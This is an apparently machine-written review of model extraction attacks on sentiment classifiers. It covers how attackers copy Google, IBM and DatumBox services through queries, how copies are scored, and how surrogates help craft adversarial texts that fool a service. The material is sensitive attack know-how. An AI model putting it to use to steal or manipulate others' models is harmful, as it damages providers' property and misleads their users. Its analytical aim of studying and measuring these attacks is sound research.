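# Whether copies of sentiment models carry over to commercial sentiment analysis services

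## How a sentiment model is copied, and how a copy is judged

Sentiment analysis automatically sorts texts by the attitude they express, such as whether a review is favourable or an email is a complaint. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and IBM have all sold it as a cloud service. A customer sends a text and gets back a result, but doesn't see the model or the texts it was trained on. Someone who sends enough texts and keeps the results can use the pairs to train a model that behaves much like the original. This is called a model extraction attack, and the original model is called the victim and the copy the surrogate.

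Published attacks of this kind on sentiment classifiers have mostly worked well for the attacker, but in most cases the researchers had built the victim model themselves. Whether the procedure also works on a commercial product, and whether a copy of one company's model is useful against another company's, are separate questions. Both answers depend on what counts as a good copy, and the same copy can score very differently on the usual measures.

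Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, introduced the attack on cloud prediction services. They queried models on Amazon's machine-learning platform and on BigML, and with between 650 and 4,013 queries per model they built copies that matched the originals on every input they tested. They had set up those models in their own accounts as stand-ins for other people's. The models were also simple. In a logistic regression with d inputs, each reported confidence value gives one equation in d + 1 unknowns, so d + 1 queries are enough to recover the whole model. The deep language models that now do sentiment analysis are far too large to solve this way, so attackers train an imitation instead.

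### What a sentiment service returns

The form of the output varies by company. Amazon Comprehend chooses among four labels, which AWS's *Sentiment* documentation lists as positive, negative, mixed and neutral, and gives each a score. In the documentation's sample response, "positive" scores about 0.95 and the other three share the remainder. An answer that gives a score for every class is called a soft label, while one that names only the top-scoring class is called a hard label.

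Google's service, by contrast, returns a single score between −1 (negative) and 1 (positive) and a magnitude, which measures the total amount of emotion in the text, according to Google Cloud's *Natural Language API Basics*. The magnitude distinguishes a text with little emotion from one in which praise and blame cancel out. Customers choose their own cut-off for "clearly positive", and in Google's example a customer starts at 0.25 and moves to 0.15 after looking at some results. The service scores the Gettysburg Address at 0.2, which is clearly positive under the second cut-off but not the first. The result of a label-by-label comparison between a surrogate and Google's service therefore depends on the cut-off chosen.

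### From queries to a trained copy

The attacker first collects texts. These need no labels, because the victim model supplies them, and they don't have to closely resemble the victim's training data. He, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Model Extraction and Adversarial Transferability, Your BERT is Vulnerable!*, used Amazon product reviews to query victims trained on Trustpilot and Yelp reviews. Krishna, Tomar and colleagues (2019), in *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs*, used sentences from Wikipedia and strings of random words. One of their queries begins "cent 1977, preparation (120 remote Program", and the victim scored it 76.54% negative.

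Next the attacker sends the texts to the victim and stores each answer beside its text. This is the step that costs money. At Google's rates, Krishna and colleagues priced 67,349 sentiment queries at $62.35, a little under a tenth of a cent each. The query budget is the number of queries the attacker can afford or the service allows.

Then comes training. The attacker rarely starts from nothing. The usual starting point is a public pretrained language model such as BERT, a network that Google trained on a large body of unlabelled text and then released. BERT already turns a sentence into a useful numerical representation, so the attacker only has to add a small output layer for the sentiment classes and adjust the whole network on the stored pairs, a process known as fine-tuning. The adjustments aim to make the following quantity, the cross-entropy loss, as small as possible:

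L = −(1/n) Σᵢ Σₖ vₖ(xᵢ) · log sₖ(xᵢ)

Here x₁ to xₙ are the n texts, k runs over the classes, and vₖ(xᵢ) and sₖ(xᵢ) are the victim's and the surrogate's scores for class k on text xᵢ.

Suppose, for example, that the victim scores a review 0.95 positive and 0.05 negative. If the surrogate scores it 0.60 and 0.40, the loss on that review is 0.53 (using natural logarithms). The loss falls to 0.20 when the surrogate matches the victim's scores exactly, and rises to 0.24 if the surrogate gives 0.99 and 0.01. A soft label therefore trains the surrogate to match the victim's confidence as well as its choice of class. A hard label in effect replaces the victim's scores with 1 and 0, which discards the victim's confidence, so the loss keeps falling as the surrogate approaches complete certainty.

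The formula does not include the human label, the verdict a person would give. *Student Surpasses Teacher* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2021) makes explicit that the victim learns from human labels on its owner's texts, while the surrogate learns only from the victim's answers on the attacker's texts. Training therefore pushes the surrogate to copy the victim's mistakes as well as its correct answers, though it does not always succeed.

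The attacker can repeat this loop. *Model Extraction Attacks Revisited* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes a general cycle of generating queries, sending them and updating the surrogate, in which the attacker uses the current surrogate to help pick the next batch of texts. The basic version has one round, with texts drawn at random. In both versions, the last step is to test the surrogate on texts that were not used in training.

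### Simulated victims, live services and two kinds of transfer

In this literature, a "commercial API" is often one of the researchers' own models. Krishna and colleagues ask the reader to assume that the victim is a commercial service, as do He and colleagues, who take their cost estimates from Google's and IBM's price lists. Both groups fine-tuned the victims themselves, which makes them simulated victims. Liang and colleagues observed that most extraction studies had worked in such controlled settings, which may differ a good deal from real ones.

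Simulation is useful because researchers know the victim's architecture, accuracy and training data, can vary one of them while holding the others fixed, and pay nothing per query. A live service is a commercial product that outsiders can reach only through its public interface. They don't know its model or training data, each query may cost money, and the company can replace the model at any time without telling anyone. Xu and colleagues are among the few who worked in both settings, with victims they trained on film reviews and with the sentiment services of Google Cloud and IBM.

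Whether laboratory results "transfer" to live services can mean two things. It can mean whether the procedure transfers, so that an attacker who repeats the same steps against a live service, using that service's own outputs as training data, gets a working surrogate of it. It can also mean whether the surrogate transfers, so that an attacker who has copied company A's model can use the copy to predict the outputs of company B's service, or to find texts that fool it, without having trained on B's outputs. This second meaning is cross-service transfer.

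Evidence that the copying procedure transfers between services is not evidence that a surrogate does, or vice versa. The procedure might work on every service and still produce surrogates that are useless outside the service they came from. Wallace, Stern and Song (2020), in *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems*, imitated the live translation systems of Google, Bing and Systran, then used the imitations to craft inputs that cause errors in live systems. If a copy of Google's system helps to attack Google's system, the procedure has transferred, but the surrogate has transferred only if it also helps to attack Bing's.

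### Three ways to score a copy

Accuracy is the share of test texts on which a model gives the human label. Fidelity is the share on which the surrogate and the victim give the same label, whether or not that label is right. For a surrogate s, a victim v and m test texts x with human labels y:

accuracy = (number of texts with s(x) = y) / m

fidelity = (number of texts with s(x) = v(x)) / m

Papers use different names for fidelity. Krishna and colleagues call it "agreement", and Tramèr and colleagues called it "extraction accuracy", an unfortunate name because fidelity is different from accuracy in the ordinary sense. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues pointed out in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (2019) that fidelity and accuracy conflict whenever the victim is imperfect, because a faithful copy has to reproduce the victim's errors and an accurate one has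 to avoid them.

Fidelity also depends heavily on which texts are used in the test. Krishna and colleagues trained five question-answering models that differed only in their random seed. The models' answers had an average overlap of 90.4 on a 100-point scale for ordinary test questions, but only 41.2 for strings of random words. Much of the apparent similarity between good models comes from their converging on the right answer, so they agree less when there isn't one.

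The remaining measure is the adversarial transfer rate. An adversarial text is one that someone has altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels it while people still read it the same way. The transfer rate is the share of adversarial texts made on one model that another model also mislabels. He and colleagues show why a surrogate is useful for making such texts. Their method uses gradients, which are calculated from a model's internal parameters, to find the words that most influence the surrogate's prediction. It then corrupts those words with plausible typing errors, such as "agg" for "egg". An attacker has the surrogate's parameters but not the victim's, so the attacker works out the alterations on the surrogate and then tries the finished texts on the victim.

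He and colleagues define transferability as the victim's rate of misclassification on the adversarial texts. Unless the experimenter first removes texts that the victim already mislabels, part of this rate may consist of errors that would have occurred anyway. One of their sentiment victims was 85.5% accurate, so it mislabelled 14.5% of the unaltered test texts. Liang and colleagues use a related measure, adversarial fidelity, which is the share of adversarial texts on which surrogate and victim give the same label. With two classes, the two measures coincide for texts that the surrogate mislabels, because there is only one wrong label. With three or four classes, the victim can give a different wrong label from the surrogate, which counts towards the transfer rate but not towards adversarial fidelity.

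A copy's accuracy, fidelity and adversarial transfer rate cannot be substituted for one another. In tests by He and colleagues, four surrogates of news-topic classifiers had almost the same accuracy, between 89.9% and 91.0%, but their adversarial transfer rates ranged from 37.2% to 59.3%. The victims and surrogates were larger and smaller versions of BERT. High fidelity on ordinary inputs also does not guarantee high fidelity on adversarial ones. Jagielski and colleagues copied an image classifier using the victim's own training set, a more generous condition than any real attacker could expect. The copies agreed with the victim on 93.4% of ordinary test images, but on only 67.1% of images altered to fool the victim.

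### How much two unrelated classifiers agree

A fidelity of 80% sounds like the mark of a fairly successful copy. It may be close to nothing. Take two sentiment classifiers with two classes, positive and negative, built by companies that have never had any contact. Each is 87% accurate, and their errors are independent, so that a mistake by one makes a mistake by the other neither more nor less likely. They agree whenever both are right and also whenever both are wrong, because with two classes there is only one wrong label. If their accuracies are a and b, the expected agreement is

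ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

which here is 0.87 × 0.87 + 0.13 × 0.13 = 0.757 + 0.017, or about 77%. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, used this formula to compare the errors of people and image classifiers. It applies just as well to a victim and a surrogate. With more classes the chance figure drops a little, since two wrong answers need not match. For four labels, with errors spread evenly over the wrong ones, it is about 76%.

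The baseline climbs steeply as classifiers improve. Geirhos and colleagues correct for it with Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic that subtracts the chance agreement from the observed agreement and divides by the most that could have remained:

κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance)

A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The table applies both formulas to two-class classifiers of equal accuracy.

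| Accuracy of both models | Agreement by chance | Kappa if fidelity is 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 58% | 0.88 |
| 80% | 68% | 0.84 |
| 87% | 77% | 0.78 |
| 95% | 90.5% | 0.47 |

The same 95% fidelity is strong evidence of copying when the models are mediocre and much weaker evidence when they are very good.

Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, interpret kappa in a way that suits model extraction. If a classifier copies another's response on some fraction of the trials and otherwise responds independently with the same accuracy, kappa equals the fraction copied. Krishna and colleagues' best sentiment surrogate was 91.4% accurate and its victim 93.1%, and the two agreed on 94.9% of the test sentences. Independent responses at these accuracies would agree on 85.7%, so kappa is about 0.64. The victim was wrong on 6.9% of the sentences and the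 surrogate on 8.6%, and they disagreed on 5.1%, so both were wrong on 5.2%. The surrogate therefore repeated about three quarters of the victim's mistakes. If their errors were independent, both would have been wrong on only 0.6% of the sentences. The surrogate does resemble the victim, but the 94.9% agreement taken alone overstates how closely.

Kappa estimates are also noisy. Klein and colleagues found that the 95% confidence interval is still about 0.2 wide with 400 test items, and that it widens when accuracies are near 100%, as those of sentiment classifiers often are. The development set of the film-review collection in Krishna and colleagues' experiment has 872 sentences. On a sample of that size, a fidelity of 94.9% has a margin of error of about 1.5 points either way, so kappa could be anywhere from roughly 0.54 to 0.75.

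Assuming that errors are independent overstates the attacker's success. Some texts are hard for every classifier, such as sarcasm, faint praise, or a good review of a bad film's soundtrack. When errors cluster on the same texts, agreement rises without any copying. For two classifiers that are each 87% accurate, agreement is 74% plus twice the share of texts that both get wrong. If half of each one's errors fall on the same texts, they agree on 87%, about ten points more than if their errors were independent.

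Research in neighbouring fields gives good evidence that different models tend to make errors on the same inputs. Geirhos and colleagues found that image classifiers of quite different designs made errors on the same images far more often than chance would predict, and were more consistent with one another than people were. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two language models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. The average was 0.423 on one dataset, where random choice would give 0.127, and 0.6 on another. Models from the same developer or with the same base architecture agreed more, and so did more accurate models. This measure is useful for sentiment services with three or four labels, but not for those with two, where two wrong answers must match. Neither study examined sentiment services, so the size of the effect there is uncertain,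 but companies that train similar architectures on similar reviews are unlikely to make independent mistakes.

A control model is a better baseline than the formula. The experimenter trains a network of the surrogate's design on ordinary human labels, without querying the victim, and measures how often it agrees with the victim. Jagielski and colleagues made a comparison of this sort, in which the victim was an image classifier trained on a billion Instagram images. They scored fidelity by a lenient measure based on each model's top five labels. A network trained on public human labels, without any of the victim's answers, reached 95.11%, and the same network trained on the victim's answers reached 96.24%. Copying therefore added 1.13 points, and reporting only the second score would have been very misleading.

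### Why a much better copy is a poor likeness

Surrogates sometimes turn out more accurate than their victims, and this has a simple arithmetical consequence for fidelity. Suppose that a victim is right on 60 texts out of 100 and its surrogate on 85. Even if the surrogate is right on all 60 of the victim's correct texts, there are 25 more on which the surrogate is right and the victim is wrong. On those 25 their labels must differ. Surrogate and victim therefore disagree on at least the difference between their accuracies, or

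fidelity ≤ 1 − |a − b|

Geirhos and colleagues derive this as the upper limit on agreement between any two decision-makers. The limit holds for any number of classes, because a right label never matches a wrong one.

In Xu and colleagues' most striking result, IBM's live service was 58.73% accurate on financial texts, while a surrogate trained on its answers averaged 85.01%. That gap of 26.28 points means the surrogate's fidelity on those texts cannot have been above 73.72%, and it may have been well below that. Xu and colleagues reported accuracy but not fidelity, which fits their aim of finding out whether an imitator could build the better product. If anything, their result is evidence against anyone being able to copy IBM's service faithfully, at least on that kind of text.

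Equal accuracies do not imply a faithful copy. Two binary classifiers that are each 87% accurate can agree on as few as 74% of texts if they never err on the same text, or on every text if they err on the same ones. When accuracies are close, fidelity has to be measured directly.

### Which score belongs to which harm

Jagielski and colleagues divide attackers by motive into thieves, who want the model for its commercial value, and attackers on reconnaissance, who want it to prepare a further attack. The attacker's motive is a good guide to which measure of the copy matters.

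Accuracy is the measure that matters to a company that trains a surrogate on a competitor's answers, whether to sell its own service or to stop paying for each query. The company wants correct verdicts on its customers' texts and has no use for the competitor's mistakes. By this measure, the surrogate trained on IBM's answers is very successful, with 85% accuracy, despite its low fidelity.

Fidelity matters to an attacker who wants to predict offline how a particular service will rate a batch of texts, errors included, or to find out whether a given text was in its training data. The second kind of attack, known as membership inference, works better when the surrogate closely reproduces the victim's confidence scores, so even label-level fidelity is a rather coarse measure for it. In both cases, only fidelity above the baseline counts, because an attacker could reach the baseline without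 querying the service.

For manipulation, the relevant measure is the adversarial transfer rate. He and colleagues imagine a competitor who collects texts that a service gets wrong and builds an advertising campaign around them. A seller might also want a negative review to be classified as positive. High fidelity on ordinary texts should help such an attacker, and Jagielski and colleagues expect more adversarial examples to transfer from a more faithful copy. But the drop from 93.4% to 67.1% in their own experiment shows how far fidelity and transfer can diverge. The only direct test is to send the texts to the service before and after altering them and compare how many it mislabels.

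## What attacks on simulated victims showed

Most of the evidence on copying sentiment classifiers comes from experiments on simulated victims, published between 2019 and 2023. With enough queries, the copies were nearly as accurate as the originals. Extraction research has since shifted towards large language models. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (2026), for example, compares six attacks on victims that return only text. The claim that live sentiment services are easy to copy still rests largely on the older experiments.

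### Copying with nonsense

Krishna and colleagues fine-tuned their sentiment victim, the large version of BERT, on SST-2, a collection of film-review sentences that people have labelled positive or negative. They then made two sets of 67,349 queries each, the same size as the victim's training set. The first set contained random strings of the 10,000 most common words in a body of Wikipedia articles, matched to real sentences only in length. The second contained actual Wikipedia sentences with the rarer words replaced by random common ones. The victim scored one sentence from the second set, "So many were produced that thousands were Brown's by coin 1973", as 98.59% positive.

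The surrogate also started from the large BERT. Trained on the victim's answers to random words, it was 90.1% accurate and had a fidelity of 92.8%, which gives a kappa of about 0.53. The Wikipedia sentences produced the better surrogate described earlier, with a kappa of 0.64. That surrogate was 91.4% accurate, compared with 93.1% for the victim, a difference of about 15 test sentences.

Krishna and colleagues also varied the number of queries and trained weaker classifiers on part of the human-labelled data. Readers can therefore compare the value of a victim's answer with that of a human label. The table gives accuracy on the film-review test sentences.

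| Number of training texts (approx.) | Human labels, film reviews | Victim's answers, Wikipedia sentences | Victim's answers, random words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,700 | 90.4% | 89.6% | 75.9% |
| 13,500 | 92.1% | 90.6% | 87.5% |
| 33,700 | 92.5% | 91.7% | 89.0% |
| 67,300 | 93.1% | 91.4% | 90.1% |
| 673,000 | not tested | 91.4% | 90.1% |

With about 6,700 Wikipedia queries, the surrogate came within a point of the accuracy of a classifier trained on the same number of human-labelled film-review sentences. Beyond about 34,000 queries, more Wikipedia sentences did not improve accuracy, even at ten times the full budget. A shortage of queries therefore does not explain why the surrogate remained a point or two below the victim.

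A surrogate can learn to judge film reviews from strings of random words largely because it starts from BERT, which has already been trained on ordinary text. Krishna and colleagues showed this on a question-answering task, using a network called QANet that had no such training. QANet scored 70.3 on a 100-point scale when it learned from a BERT victim's answers to real questions, but only 54.0 when the queries were built from Wikipedia text. A surrogate that started from BERT dropped much less, from 90.6 to 86.1.

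Sentiment was also easier to copy than the other tasks tested. On natural language inference, where a model judges whether one sentence follows from another, the same method produced a surrogate that was 77.8% accurate, compared with 85.8% for the victim. Sentiment may be easier because single words carry much of it, so even a random string can contain words that affect the victim's score.

### Copying with other companies' reviews

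He and colleagues used Amazon reviews as queries, which were more natural material. Their Trustpilot victim was trained on 22,142 reviews and their Yelp victim on 520,000. When they sent each victim as many queries as it had training texts, the Trustpilot surrogate was 85.3% accurate, against 85.5% for its victim, and the Yelp surrogate was 94.1% accurate, against 95.6%. The Trustpilot gap is well within the sampling error of a test set of 2,767 reviews.

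Reducing the number of queries lowered the surrogates' accuracy more on Trustpilot than on Yelp. With a tenth of the full query budget, accuracy fell to 80.0% on Trustpilot and 92.4% on Yelp, but a tenth of the Yelp budget is still 52,000 queries, more than twice the full Trustpilot budget. With five times the full budget, accuracy reached 85.8% on Trustpilot and 95.0% on Yelp.

News articles also worked, but less well. At the full budget, they produced surrogates that were 84.2% accurate on Trustpilot and 91.1% on Yelp. *Killing One Bird with Two Stones* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2021) used the same two collections and found that surrogates were more accurate when the queries shared more wording with the test texts. Amazon reviews contained 52.7% of the individual words in the Yelp test reviews and 2.6% of the five-word sequences, compared with 38.7% and 0.2% for news.

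He and colleagues reported their surrogates' accuracy but not their fidelity. Given the accuracies reported, the Trustpilot victim and its surrogate could have agreed on anywhere from about 71% to 99.8% of the test reviews, so it is unknown how many of the victim's mistakes the surrogate repeated.

### Copying with a few hundred queries

Tens of thousands of queries may be cheap, but they are easy to notice. In *MeaeQ*, Dai, Lv and colleagues (2023) tested how well an attacker could copy a model with far fewer. They trained smaller BERT models as victims on SST-2 and on IMDB, a collection of full-length film reviews. The victims returned only hard labels.

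The method is designed to get useful information from every query. The attacker starts with sentences from Wikipedia and uses a public language model to estimate the probability that the statement "This is a movie review" follows from each one. Only sentences that score at least 0.95 are kept, and many of these come from articles about films and describe critics' verdicts. The attacker then groups the remaining sentences into as many clusters as there are queries available, and sends the victim the sentence nearest the centre of each cluster. This avoids using several queries on nearly the same question.

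The table compares the method with a random choice of Wikipedia sentences. Each figure is an average over ten runs.

| Victim | Queries | Fidelity, random sentences | Fidelity, selected sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 201 | 67.8% | 82.5% |
| SST-2 | 335 | 76.6% | 84.5% |
| SST-2 | 536 | 78.6% | 86.5% |
| IMDB | 120 | 53.4% | 65.3% |
| IMDB | 200 | 59.8% | 73.4% |
| IMDB | 320 | 63.2% | 79.9% |

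Selection clearly helps. With 120 random sentences, the IMDB surrogate did little better than chance, and selection added about twelve points. However, results at that budget varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 9.1 points. Text closer to the victim's training data helped even more than selection. When Dai and colleagues drew 320 queries at random from the IMDB training reviews, fidelity reached 84.7%.

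With 536 queries, the SST-2 surrogate reached a fidelity of 86.5%, but much of that agreement with the victim could be due to chance. The victim was 92.6% accurate and the surrogate 84.8%, so they would have agreed on about 80% of the sentences even if their errors were independent. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is roughly 0.34 for this surrogate and roughly 0.31 for the IMDB surrogate with 320 queries. With a few hundred queries, the attacker got a usable sentiment classifier that only modestly resembled its victim.

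Dai and colleagues also attacked one commercial model, ChatGPT, which they instructed to act as a hate-speech detector. In the best of ten runs, a surrogate trained on about 1,500 of ChatGPT's answers agreed with it on 85.4% of the test texts. OpenAI had trained the model, so this victim was not simulated in the same sense as the others, but the researchers wrote the instruction that made it a classifier and chose its two labels. The task was also not sentiment analysis.

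### What "API" and the dollar figures meant

Krishna and colleagues and Chen and colleagues both queried their own models, although the titles of their papers refer to "BERT-based APIs". An API is the interface through which one program uses another, and the word suggests a company's paid service. Chen and colleagues say they studied extraction mainly "through simulated experiments". Krishna and Papernot (2020) summarize the work by Krishna and colleagues in *How to steal modern NLP systems with gibberish?*, which describes a victim "assumed to be a BERT-based classifier".

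Krishna and colleagues estimated their costs with Google's price calculator, counting any text of more than 1,000 characters as several queries. Their $62.35 for the sentiment attack matches 67,349 queries at a dollar per thousand, with the first 5,000 free. Their most expensive attack, at $516.05, was on a yes-or-no question-answering task. Google sold no service for that task, so they used its rates for sentiment and entity analysis. He and colleagues' figures amount to about a dollar per thousand texts at Google and three dollars at IBM, or $22.10 and $66.30 for the Trustpilot attack and $520 and $1,560 for Yelp.

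These are sensible estimates of what the answers would have cost, and Krishna and colleagues noted that an attacker could pay less by using the free allowance on several accounts. But no company supplied any answers in these attacks. The estimates show that an attacker could have afforded the answers, but not whether those answers would have produced a surrogate of the same quality.

Researchers have good reasons to use simulated victims. In *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025) point out that copying a live model, even for research, may damage its owner's intellectual property, and that some measurements are impossible when the model and its task are hidden. They still recommend testing new attacks on real services as well, because a real attacker would face those conditions.

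### The argument from the laboratory to a live service

To conclude from these experiments that an attacker could copy a commercial sentiment service about as well, one has to assume several things about the attacker and the service. Papers often leave such assumptions unstated. When Oliynyk and colleagues reviewed 47 papers on copying image classifiers, only a small fraction had set out explicitly what the attacker knew and could do, and the reviewers had to reconstruct most of it from the experiments. For sentiment services, the argument needs five premises:

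1. The attacker can choose a suitable architecture for the surrogate.
2. The attacker's texts resemble the data on which the victim was trained.
3. The victim's answers arrive in a format that the attacker can use for training.
4. The service allows enough queries.
5. The service stays the same throughout the attack.

If all five hold, it is reasonable to expect the laboratory result to carry over. They held in the simulations because the researchers set up the experiment that way, so the attack's success could not show whether they also hold for a live service.

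A matching architecture was the easiest condition to guarantee. In their main experiments, Krishna and colleagues, He and colleagues, and Dai and colleagues all started the victim and the surrogate from the same public version of BERT. The two models therefore began with identical parameters, apart from the small output layer, and the surrogate only had to reproduce the changes that fine-tuning had made to the victim. Chen and colleagues explicitly assume that the attacker has the pretrained model that the victim's owner used. He and colleagues also tested victims and surrogates with different architectures, but they chose both from a few well-known public models.

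The researchers could find suitable texts because they knew what kind of data the victims were trained on. Dai and colleagues could filter Wikipedia for sentences about films only because they knew that their victims judged film reviews. In another study, He and colleagues tried both reviews and news on each victim, and in later experiments used whichever came from the same domain as the victim's data. They compared the two using labelled texts from the victim's own dataset, which a real attacker would not normally have.

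Krishna and colleagues relied least on this kind of knowledge, since their queries had little to do with films. But they too tested the surrogate on sentences from the collection that had supplied the victim's training data. Victims tend to be accurate on such texts, which probably makes them easier to copy. In *Attackers Can Do Better*, Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2025) trained surrogates under 180 conditions for each of three image classifiers. The surrogates reproduced the victims' correct labels much more reliably than their incorrect ones, so fidelity was higher when the victim was more accurate. If sentiment classifiers behave the same way, a simulation that tests the victim on familiar material will overstate how well the attack works.

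The researchers chose the format of the victim's answers. The victim returned soft labels in the main experiments of Krishna and colleagues and of He and colleagues. Dai and colleagues made the task harder by allowing only hard labels, and Krishna and colleagues did the same in a side experiment. In all of these experiments, the victim, the surrogate and the human labels in the test set used the same classes, so nobody had to decide how to count a score of 0.2 or a label of "mixed". Some of the data had also been simplified in advance. The Yelp collection counts one- and two-star reviews as negative and four- and five-star reviews as positive, and leaves out three-star reviews.

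A model on the researchers' own computer has no daily query limit and no staff who might close an account. Krishna and colleagues and He and colleagues therefore set their query budgets as multiples of the victim's training set, whose size an outsider wouldn't know. The largest budget for the Yelp victim was 2.6 million queries. Chen and colleagues assume that the attacker limits queries to avoid alarming the provider, but they too went up to five times the size of the training set. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) observes that such attacks all send many queries that look plausible individually but may form a suspicious pattern together. Nobody was watching for that pattern in these simulations. The attacks by Dai and colleagues depend much less on the absence of limits and monitoring, because they need only a few hundred queries.

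The simulated attacks relied on a victim that did not change, a condition that is easy to overlook. Once the researchers had trained a victim, they saved it and used the same file to answer every query and classify the test texts. All the training answers therefore came from a single model, and fidelity clearly meant agreement with that model. Oliynyk and colleagues describe the models behind real services as "dynamically changing" and advise researchers who test on them to find a set-up that does not evolve, which a simulation provides from the start.

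The experiments relaxed some of the premises, but mostly one or two at a time. He et al. combined less suitable texts with small budgets, but still gave the attacker full probabilities and a matching architecture. A surrogate that works under each handicap separately may not work under all of them at once. Dai et al. came closest to a full test. Their attacker worked with hard labels, Wikipedia text and a few hundred queries, and in a separate experiment on hate speech the architectures differed as well. But the attacker still knew exactly what kind of text the victim had been trained to judge, and the victim never changed.

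## What happened when commercial services were copied

Only a few published experiments have attacked text classifiers that companies were offering to the public. The researchers could not set up the conditions used in the simulations, but their attacks still produced working surrogates. It is harder to say how closely the surrogates resembled the services, partly because the two main studies measured different things.

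### An early test with a daily limit

One of the first live targets was DatumBox's text-analysis service, which classified texts as subjective or objective. This task is close to sentiment analysis because it separates opinion from statements of fact. The service returned only a label, without confidence scores, and a free account allowed 1,000 queries a day.

Shi, Sagduyu and colleagues (2018), in *Active Deep Learning Attacks under Strict Rate Limitations for Online API Calls*, collected a commercial service's labels for 10,000 tweets, which would take one account ten days. They trained a small neural network on half of them and tested it on the rest. The network had no pretraining, and its only input was how often each of the 2,000 most common words appeared in a tweet. It disagreed with the service on about 13% of the test tweets, a fidelity of about 87%. This figure is somewhat inflated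 because the researchers chose the network's settings using the same test tweets.

With 100 training tweets, disagreement was between 31% and 34%. The researchers then tried active learning, in which the attacker sends the victim only texts that the current surrogate classifies with low confidence. After about 1,000 more queries chosen this way, disagreement fell to 19%, compared with 31% after the same number of randomly chosen tweets. The comparison used only 100 test tweets, so the true benefit could be much smaller or larger.

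The same team copied the service again a year later, with quite different results. *Generative Adversarial Networks for Black-Box API Attacks with Limited Training Data* (Shi, Sagduyu and colleagues, 2019) reports that a surrogate trained on 3,000 tweets disagreed with DatumBox on 25.8% of the test tweets. One trained on 100 tweets disagreed on 45%, which is little better than guessing. Adding 100 synthetic training examples, generated by another network from the 100 real ones, reduced disagreement to 27.4%, but adding 300 reduced it only to 31.8%. The two studies used different numbers of words and different network sizes, which may have affected fidelity as much as the number of queries did. Neither study used a pretrained language model, so both probably understate what a later attacker could achieve.

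### The same attack on simulated and live victims

Xu and colleagues made the most direct comparison between simulated and commercial victims, using one method on both and testing all the surrogates on the same texts. Their simulated victims were BERT and RoBERTa, a later variant of BERT. They fine-tuned both on 25,000 long film reviews from IMDB. Their commercial victims were the sentiment services of Google Cloud and IBM. Every surrogate started from BERT.

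The queries came from SST, the source of the short film-review sentences in several of the simulated attacks, and from a collection of financial texts with human sentiment labels. Each surrogate was trained and tested on texts from the same collection. The simulated victims had not been trained on the kind of text used to test them, and the live ones had probably been trained on little financial text.

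The table gives each victim's accuracy and its surrogate's average accuracy over five runs. The last column is based on the rule that a surrogate and its victim must disagree on a share of examples at least as large as the difference between their accuracies.

| Test texts | Victim | Victim's accuracy | Surrogate's accuracy | Gain (points) | Highest possible fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Simulated, BERT | 87.92% | 90.13% | 2.21 | 97.79% |
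| Film reviews | Simulated, RoBERTa | 89.40% | 90.72% | 1.32 | 98.68% |
| Film reviews | Google Cloud | 84.62% | 88.26% | 3.64 | 96.36% |
| Film reviews | IBM | 87.26% | 89.17% | 1.91 | 98.09% |
| Financial texts | Simulated, BERT | 74.94% | 83.59% | 8.65 | 91.35% |
| Financial texts | Simulated, RoBERTa | 80.00% | 88.76% | 8.76 | 91.24% |
| Financial texts | Google Cloud | 68.35% | 83.85% | 15.50 | 84.50% |
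| Financial texts | IBM | 58.73% | 85.01% | 26.28 | 73.72% |

Judged by accuracy, the procedure clearly carried over, as all eight surrogates outperformed their victims. On both kinds of text, the surrogates of the live services were on average about 1.7 points less accurate than those of the simulated victims. For financial texts, that gap is too small to mean much. The test set had only 396 texts, and when Xu and colleagues repeated the simulated attacks for another experiment, the surrogates' accuracy on those texts was 0.9 and 1.6 points lower.

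On film reviews, the copies ranked in the same order of accuracy as the models they copied, with Google's service lowest, followed by IBM's, BERT and RoBERTa. The copies of the commercial services could therefore be less accurate simply because the services themselves were, and not because copying a commercial service reduces accuracy further.

The attack was also cheap. Xu and colleagues estimated the cost of the film-review queries at $5 for Google and nothing for IBM, and the financial queries fell within both services' free allowances. These estimates cover the full collections of 9,613 film-review sentences and 1,968 financial texts, including the test texts. An attacker who didn't want to measure the victim's accuracy could have sent about a fifth fewer texts.

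### Why the largest gains came from the weakest victims

On financial texts, the live surrogates were 84% and 85% accurate, similar to the simulated ones at 84% and 89%. The gain of 26 points over IBM was larger than the gain of 9 points over a simulated victim mainly because IBM's service was less accurate to begin with. It was 16 points less accurate than the weaker simulated victim, which accounts for nearly all of the 18-point difference between their surrogates' gains.

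A copy can be more accurate than the service it imitates when some of the service's mistakes are inconsistent. Suppose the service labels ten similar sentences about rising profits, six as positive and four as negative. A copy that treats the ten sentences alike will learn the more common answer and label all ten positive, which corrects four mistakes without any human labels. If the service instead mislabels every sentence about falling costs as negative, the copy has no correct labels to learn from and repeats the mistake.

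One of Xu and colleagues' experiments on defences is a good test of this explanation. They added random noise to the scores of their simulated victims. At the highest noise level, the BERT victim's accuracy on financial texts fell to 58.33%, almost the same as IBM's, but its surrogate was still 76.41% accurate, a gain of 18 points and about twice the gain without noise. The RoBERTa victim fell to 65.42% and its surrogate reached 82.03%, a gain of nearly 17 points, close to the result for Google. Making a simulated victim less accurate was enough to produce gains of the size seen on live services.

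IBM's surrogate gained more than this kind of noise would explain, so IBM's scores probably contained more information than its accuracy suggests. This may be because of how the researchers converted the scores into labels, which they do not describe. For example, if they counted texts that IBM called neutral as errors, its measured accuracy would be low even where its scores leaned toward the correct label.

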